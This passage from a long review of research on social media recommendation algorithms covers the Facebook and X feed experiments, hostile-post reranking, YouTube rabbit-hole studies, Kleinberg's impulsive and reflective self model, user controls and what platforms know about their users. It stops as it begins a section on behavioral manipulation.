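During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the control group's feed and that the original paper had not mentioned them.

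Guess's team found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and had applied throughout the experiment, untrustworthy content would have been only about 22% less common under the ordinary algorithm than in the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). The fall began on 3 November, nearly halfway through the experiment, so the correction should be smaller. But a surge in election rumours may have hidden part of the fall, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

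The criticism applies most directly to the findings about what people saw. It also limits the result on attitudes, because for about half of the experiment the chronological feed was being compared with an unusually cautious emergency version of Facebook's algorithm. If the ordinary version polarises people and the emergency version does not, the experiment could have missed part of the effect. Guess's team had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but not that this one had changed partway through the experiment.

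The argument then widened to Meta's role in the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly rejected the charge that the project had let Meta control how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence, but called the studies rigorous and transparent. Complete independence would not solve the control-group problem, since independent researchers can also compare a chronological feed with an atypical algorithm.

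### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Facebook experiment had used the algorithmic feed for years, so it tested only the effect of stopping. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both starting and stopping, without X's involvement. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic tab and a chronological one. The polling company YouGov recruited US users who were on X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Of these, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers paid participants to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer.

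This produced four groups, whose answers at the end were as follows.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
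| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Turning on the algorithm moved views by 4.7 points on Republican priorities (such as inflation, immigration and crime), 5.5 points on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 7.4 points on Zelensky. All three effects are statistically significant but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Zelensky runs from 1.8 to 13 points, and the lower bounds for the other two are below one point.

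Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views by more than a point. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as 0.12. In the table, the three groups that had recently used the algorithm gave similar political answers, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. One would expect this pattern if the algorithm shifts people's views and the shift lasts.

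People became more critical of the Trump investigations, but neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party they identified with.

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The algorithm raised the conservative share more, but participants still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. More than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans.

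The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, whose posts would remain in the feed after the user turned the algorithm off. People who had used the algorithm for years would already follow such accounts, and turning it off did not lead them to unfollow any. If this explanation is right, the off switch that some laws require would come too late to reverse the effect for many users.

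The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people in this comparison, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. That difference is also smaller than the change in views about Zelensky, so many of those who changed their minds had probably not started following a conservative account for the first time. They may have been influenced just by reading what the algorithm showed them. The researchers did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, which would have tested directly whether the new views last.

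The switched-on comparison rests on 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They were slightly older than the other users and more likely to have been to college and to use X for serious news. Reweighting the data to remove such differences did not change the results, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control one's feed, that might also affect how someone reacts to an algorithm. For most participants, the researchers had to rely on self-reports of whether they had used the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among people who ran the extension, 89% were on the assigned feed.

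The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to establish this firmly. The finding applies to X as it was in the summer of 2023, months after Elon Musk bought the company and a year before he endorsed Trump.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more material from untrustworthy sources, and these effects could have cancelled each other out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, instead changed the position of one kind of post. *Science* published the study in 2025.

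The experiment used a browser extension to reorder X's algorithmic feed before participants saw it. A large language model (the technology behind chatbots) checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. About one post in ten had at least four of these features and was counted as hostile. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the 1,256 participants used X normally for three days, then spent a week with either the altered feed or, in the control groups, the usual one.

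| | Exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

Both changes in warmth are statistically significant, though the confidence intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Three-quarters of participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

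When asked inside the feed during Piccardi's experiment, people felt about five points less angry, on a scale of 0 to 100, if the extension had moved hostile posts down, and five points angrier if it had added more. These differences were no longer significant in the survey the day after the experiment ended. The shift in warmth was still present in that survey, but nobody measured it again. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) also measured immediate reactions. People thought better of their own side and worse of the other after reading posts selected by Twitter's engagement ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed.

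The participants all used X in a web browser, and at least 5% of their feed was political. The control groups kept X's ordinary algorithm, so the comparison measures the effect of altering that algorithm, not the effect of using it.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three platforms (Facebook, Reddit and X) and six months (September 2024 to February 2025). They randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that defied stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that should appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

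On average, the alternative rankings reduced the difference between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, and reduced the researchers' full index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only two were individually significant, those for the ranking that lowered insults and outrage and the one that added news. Part of the reduction in the warmth gap came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. With ten main outcomes, one result significant at the 5% level would be weak evidence on its own, but this one fits what Piccardi's team found on X.

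The changed feeds had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent a little less time each day on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds more on X, so a less polarising feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform, at least on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual ranking on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because creators would adapt to it, but their experiment could not test this.

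### YouTube and the rabbit hole

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos. Videos of Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. She thought YouTube might be among the century's most powerful instruments of radicalisation. This "rabbit hole" theory goes further than the filter bubble theory, because it holds that people see ever more extreme versions of their own side.

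Some early audits supported part of her description. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022), one web crawler reached conspiracy theories from videos about martial arts and tiny houses. Another study in the review found that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos over time, though people who started with one could still be recommended more.

An audit of recommendations cannot show whether a person who watches extreme videos was led to them or went looking for them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts, or bots, to separate these two explanations. They gave each bot a real person's viewing history. One bot then watched what that person had watched next, while others with the same history followed the recommendations by a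 fixed rule, such as always taking the first one. If the person's path is more partisan than those of the bots following recommendations, the difference comes from the person's choices.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, especially when those people had been heavy consumers of it. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon became moderate too. This is strong evidence that YouTube's algorithm at that time did not drive most partisan viewing. But the experiment can't show whether recommendations persuade people, because bots can't be persuaded. Like the Netflix model, the method also counts any taste that earlier recommendations created as the viewer's own.

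*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

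The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Averaged over the three experiments, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with balanced recommendations. Random clicking would have produced a change of about 12 points, so much of the effect may simply reflect which videos were recommended.

Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations had significant effects only in the third experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The first video itself affected moderates' opinions in some comparisons, so the questions could detect persuasion.

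The fourth experiment directly tested the rabbit hole hypothesis by assigning people to watch a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect. Liu and colleagues also found that the videos YouTube actually recommended after extreme ones on these topics were slightly more moderate. An earlier audit by Haroon and others had found that extremity rose slightly along chains of recommendations.

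The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of daily viewing. They covered only two familiar issues and could have missed effects on a small group of unusually susceptible people. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so Tufekci may have been right about the version she used.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the Facebook and X findings disappears when one compares the same intervention on each platform. Guess's team only turned the algorithm off, and turning it off on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Studies in which people left a platform also fit this explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier's team cites one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation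 reduced support for Trump, but the result fell short of the researchers' preset significance threshold. People who leave Facebook also lose friends' posts, groups and advertisements, so neither study isolates the effect of losing followed accounts.

The on/off asymmetry can't explain the whole pattern, because affective polarisation did not change when the algorithm was turned off on Facebook or when it was turned on on X. The outcome being measured probably matters too. Many people will have had only a loose opinion of Zelensky in 2023, whereas they have usually felt the same way about the two parties for years. Yet Piccardi's team changed feelings about the other party within a week. They did so by changing exposure to the posts most likely to affect those feelings, while switching feeds on X mainly gave people more activist and entertainment posts and less news.

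The positive results on polarisation are also so small that they hardly contradict the null ones. Gauthier's estimate of the effect of switching on X's algorithm is close to zero for partisanship and affective polarisation combined, with a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations either way. A true effect as large as the 0.027 found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could easily have gone undetected.

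Platforms differ in how much political content they carry and in which direction it leans. About half of the posts that Gauthier's team recorded on X were political, against 13.5% of the Facebook feed in 2020, although the two studies classified posts differently. Bot audits have found opposite leanings on YouTube and TikTok. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reports a skew to the left, while *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) reports a skew towards Republican videos. These audits measure exposure, so they cannot establish that YouTube makes people more liberal or that TikTok makes them more conservative. No experiment on Facebook, TikTok or YouTube has switched an algorithm on for people new to it, so the asymmetry could be specific to X.

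Differences in study length explain little of the difference in results so far. Studies found an effect on party feelings after one week, none after three months and a small one after six months, but each study changed something different. All of these periods are short compared with the decade or more that many people have spent on ranked feeds. A longer experiment would also need to change the feeds of whole communities to detect any response from creators.

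### A changed opinion and a changed preference

Some of the political results that look like preference shifts may reflect changes in belief, because opinions combine what people care about with what they believe, and a survey answer does not separate the two. Someone who used to rank climate change above crime and now ranks crime first may care about different things, or may have changed their beliefs about either problem.

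Suppose Carla ranks crime third among her political concerns, then ranks it first after seven weeks of posts about shoplifting and carjackings. At least three explanations are possible, and Gauthier's team would have recorded the same answer in each case. She may have come to value public order more, which would be a change in preference. She may care about it as much as before but now think that crime is soaring, in which case she would rank it third again after seeing reliable figures that showed a fall. Or crime may have come to mind first when she opened the survey because she had just read about it.

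Answers to the question about the Trump investigations depend even more on belief. Participants could object that the investigations undermined democracy or were an attempt to stop his campaign, and both are claims about what prosecutors were doing. A person can come to accept these claims without changing what they want from politics, which may be why views of the investigations changed while party loyalty did not. Whether the change was in the person's interest depends partly on whether the claims were true, which the experiment did not test.

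An opinion formed on false information can decide a vote, so it matters even if nobody's preferences have changed. It can also change preferences later. If Carla believes that crime is soaring, she has a reason to click on posts about it and to follow the activists who write them. The recommender then treats her clicks and follows as evidence that she likes such posts, and she may come to like them after reading them for a year.

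## Do feeds show people what they say they want, and can users correct them?

If Carla would rather read less about crime but opens every post about it, her feed is serving her badly, whether or not it has changed her mind. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of failure mathematically. It compares the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A kind host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more will refill it and make things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The platform in the model fails its users because it measures their welfare by how long they stay, even though their welfare is its only aim and advertising plays no part.

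### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, comparing the rest of the session with other uses of the time. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare.

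An item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth $W$. After each item, interest lasts for another with probability $q$. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness". The reflective self therefore stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that the user gains nothing, but can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each at a cost of $W$:

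$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. In the following example, $v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1.

| Feed | Items before interest ends | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
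| Very moreish | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The very moreish feed and the more interesting one both lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14. An experiment that measured only session length would give them equal scores, although the moreish feed cuts the user's benefit from 5 to 1 and the more interesting feed raises it to 7. If a platform keeps increasing moreishness alone, sessions get longer until the benefit reaches zero, at 15 items in this example. Any further increase makes the user quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

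The user's tastes stay the same throughout. Content that keeps people wanting more isn't always bad, though. If the most gripping items are also somewhat more valuable, engagement and welfare rise together up to a point, after which only engagement rises.

One can object that the pleasure people get from following their impulses should count too. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to accept the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Actual and ideal preferences do seem to conflict in practice, and someone who cares mainly about enjoyment could favor recommendations based on the actual ones.

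### What people thought of the tweets chosen for them

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the two kinds of preference on a real feed. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

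The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to improve how readers felt on all four measures, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

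Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked, but for political tweets, chronological order came closer to what they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed did better on the company's usual measure, the time people spent on the site.

The researchers then made a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. Many people apparently say they want to see less disagreement.

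That result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Each person had rated only about twenty, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from political opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from would have more room to do this. The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

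### Likes, replies and personal values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated why feeds show people things that annoy them. The researchers, mainly at MIT and Stanford, collected the feeds of 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, and the researchers calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

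They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with other rankings of the same values, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (0.30), but the algorithm tended slightly to promote values they ranked lower (−0.15). The table splits the results by party.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
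|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but some of their replies were to posts they wanted to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the code X published in 2023 gave them up to 27 times as much weight as likes. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a feedback loop in which a user argues with a post, the system learns to predict that the user will reply to similar posts, and it then shows the user more of those posts.

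Stanford's summary of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study's table shows the opposite for likes and reposts. The argument therefore depends on replies, and there are few of them. The researchers had 961 engagement events whose values they could label, from 149 people, which implies about 65 replies. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the feedback loop causally.

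People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who ranks tradition near the bottom, for example, may still want to read what traditionalists are saying. Participants thought the algorithm matched their values slightly, which could mean that they hadn't noticed the mismatch or that it didn't bother them much.

Some support for the loop has come from X. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. In July 2026 X multiplied the weight on a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X achieved this by changing which replies count most, without asking users anything.

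Others would let users state their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a prototype in which users set a weight for each value and the software reorders their feeds to match. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". That would be much the same problem as the one-sided feeds that Twitter users' own ratings produced.

### If people dislike ranked feeds, why do they use them?

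People spend a lot of time on algorithmic feeds even when they have alternatives. Most of the people in Gauthier's experiment had already been using X's algorithmic tab, and Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on the platforms after Guess's team switched them to chronological feeds. A defender of ranking could reasonably argue that this behavior is better evidence of what people want than their complaints are.

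Part of the answer is that the algorithmic feed was X's default, and many people never change a default. Kleinberg's model gives another reason for caution, because in it opening the app shows only that the user's reflective self expects to gain something, which is true of both the feed worth 7 and the feed worth 1.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026) found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the poll, suggested that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. That would be a preference shift, but there are more mundane explanations for the difference between heavy users and Americans overall.

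Heavy users may get better recommendations because the system has more data on them, or people who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more as a result. Age could also produce the pattern. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If 60% of the heaviest users were under 30 and how much people used social media had no effect on their answer, the heaviest users would split 37% for algorithmic feeds and 41% for chronological ones, which is much closer to their actual answers than to the national ones.

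The share of people under 30 who prefer algorithmic feeds has also risen, from 38% in March 2023. Young people may have grown used to the algorithms, or the algorithms may have improved.

The role of habit is harder to assess. A survey gives people a moment to reflect, so heavy users who choose the algorithm probably don't all wish they could stop scrolling. But 38% of the heaviest users would rather have a chronological feed. If they spend most of their time on ranked feeds, the default on most large platforms, their heavy use is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

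An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning people to a feed at random, as Gauthier's team did, and asking them some months later which feed they would keep. If people given the algorithm favoured it more often than people given the other feed, selection and age could not explain the difference. Switching participants to the other feed for a few weeks and asking again would then help to distinguish satisfaction from familiarity.

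The wording of a poll matters as well. When YouGov asked about each system separately in an older survey, 76% called chronological order a good idea and 48% said so of algorithmic order, so some people must have approved of both. People who prefer chronological order in principle also may not prefer the posts it shows them. The Twitter users who rated individual tweets slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, except on politics.

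### Do the buttons work?

Users who dislike what they see can leave, switch feeds where the platform allows it, or try to correct the recommendations. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used data from volunteers to test the buttons YouTube offers for this. Even the most effective one prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations.

Many people don't know that such buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 US adults who used YouTube and found that 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that only about 29% of a sample of 27,000 users of Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform, gave negative feedback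 on at least one video during the study period, although the average user watched more than 7,000. Every video a person watches or skips also gives the system some evidence, so button presses are a small part of the evidence it receives.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited the controls in TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts. Each account simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 videos from the results and then watching every video on the topic among 200 recommended ones. The researchers then made several copies of each account by replaying its viewing history. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then marked it "Not interested".

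Skipping videos and pressing the button both reduced the amount of the topic in the feed. The button usually worked better, even though the accounts using it had just watched the videos they were rejecting. But TikTok hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

For the last 200 videos, half of these copies went back to watching the topic. Many soon had feeds full of it again, which Kaplan and colleagues call a relapse. This happened more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. The accounts followed fixed rules, though, and watched every video on their topic that appeared, so the audit can't show how often this would happen to real users.

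Some users instead try to steer their feeds through their behaviour. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described deliberately watching videos to the end, refreshing the feed or liking posts to influence what the system recommended. One participant who had finished a long video had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo its effect on the feed. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or moved to another when the recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. A company can tell from such departures that users were dissatisfied, but not what was wrong with the recommendations.

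### When an instruction and a click disagree

The newest controls let people state what they want in more detail. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics inferred from their activity and lets them change it. Instagram tested the tool on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Facebook announced controls in October 2026 that use a large language model to interpret instructions in users' own words. Recommendations can change within the same session.

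Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already uses, and Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when the two conflict. As an invented example, suppose that "less sports betting" lowers the score of betting videos by 1, and that each betting video the user finishes raises it by 0.05. After the user finishes 20 of them, the score is back where it started, although the user never withdrew the instruction. Something similar may have happened to the TikTok accounts that went back to their old topics.

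There is a case for letting behaviour override users' instructions. People forget what they have asked for, and some instructions describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asked for less politics in January may want to follow an election in November. A system that ignored their every click on political news would hold them to an old preference, as would the fixed user models that Kasirzadeh and Evans warned about.

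But a click is more ambiguous than an instruction. Trattner's example is a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. When the results are reassuring, the person loses interest, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the person asks it to stop and then opens one more article, that click is weak evidence of a change of mind. For someone trying to give up gambling, watching a betting video to the end may be the behaviour that the instruction was meant to prevent.

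Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" could adapt to later behaviour. This seems right for definite requests such as "no betting videos until March". It is less helpful for open-ended requests, which are probably more common, because someone still has to decide how long "less" lasts. TikTok does not guarantee a pause or removal through its topic controls, which it says do not remove a subject entirely.

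When a user's instructions and behaviour diverge, a platform could instead ask the user which to follow. On Kleinberg's account, the timing would matter, because a prompt between two videos at midnight might get the impulsive self's answer. It would be better to ask the next morning, before the user opens the feed.

Most companies have a financial reason to favour clicks, because they earn more when people stay longer. That reason is weaker if showing people what they say they want brings them back. At a workshop described in the Twitter audit, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention.

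Outsiders could check how long an instruction keeps affecting a feed by copying an account, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Only one copy would get the instruction, and both would watch the same videos for several weeks. The result is harder to judge when the instruction is in plain language. Trattner gives the example of a user who asks to keep a local newspaper in the feed but see fewer disaster videos. If the newspaper posts a video of a flood, the user might reasonably expect to see it or not to see it, and the platform has to guess.

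## What do platforms know that users do not, and what does it let them do?

A platform knows more than its users about most matters, though it may have to guess what a user means by "fewer disaster videos". It has better information about how similar people behave, what the items are like, what the ranking optimises and what experiments on users have shown. A user who learns about one of these still knows less than the platform about the others. For example, someone who has read X's published weights still doesn't know which of tonight's videos people like them tend to regret watching.

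### How much users know about ranking

Luo and colleagues report that the Chinese company that ran the celebrity sleep reminders earns commission on the virtual gifts viewers send to live-streamers. This gives the company a reason to keep people in the app. Viewers see the videos but not the ranking weights or the business goals behind them.

Most people now know that software selects what they see. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), from the UK's communications regulator, found that 85% of internet users said they were aware of algorithms tailoring content, up from 81% in 2023. It is less clear how well people understand the selection. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults on Facebook felt they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not (reported in Meyer, 2018).

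People can also know that platforms rank content and still not notice it when they use their feeds. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* summarises a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, in which 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. The survey comes from a report about minors, so its results may not hold for adults.

Users' knowledge of data collection has a similar gap. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) surveyed 7,533 UK adults in autumn 2025. According to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, 89% of users knew that companies collect their data, but only 31% could identify how. These figures don't measure whether people know what makes an item rank higher, which they would need to know to judge the ranking.

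### What experiments tell the company

Facebook's best-known experiment on its users ran for a week in January 2012 and covered 689,003 people. The company hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. In 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, by about one word in a thousand. The users did not know they were taking part, and the study caused an outcry. Such a small change in word choice is weak evidence of a change in mood, but the company could detect it and no individual user could have.

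Companies don't always publish what they find. Court filings unsealed in November 2025, from a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other platforms, describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried this finding, while Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. They also gave up the whole service, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

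### What other people's data reveal

Suppose Leila has not told a shopping site that she is pregnant. She buys unscented soap and a vitamin supplement. Of 1,000 earlier customers who bought both in the same month, 600 were buying nappies eight months later, compared with 20 in every 1,000 customers overall. The site can therefore estimate that there is about a 60% chance Leila is expecting a baby. The estimate combines her two purchases with other customers' records, so she can't prevent it just by not mentioning her pregnancy.

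Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, represent this with a simple sum. What consumer $i$ would pay for a product is

$$w_i = \theta + \theta_i$$

where $\theta$ is common to everyone in the market and $\theta_i$ is personal. A company can estimate $\theta$ entirely from other people. If the two parts vary independently and contribute equally to the variance, knowing $\theta$ halves the variance of the company's estimate for someone who has disclosed nothing at all.

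As the number of consumers grows, each person's data adds less to what the company can learn from everyone else, so the company can pay each of them very little for it. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why people give up private data for small rewards. Someone who refused would lose the reward and gain very little protection.

In their model, sharing data can help or hurt consumers. People who are unsure of their own tastes benefit from learning about others' experiences, which is how recommendations help. But the seller can use the same data to charge each person closer to the most they would pay. Consumers who already know their preferences well learn little from the pooled data, while the seller learns a lot.

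### Products that look better than they are

A platform also learns from other customers' data which items disappoint people, and when. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models what a platform might do with that knowledge. The working-paper version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the details.

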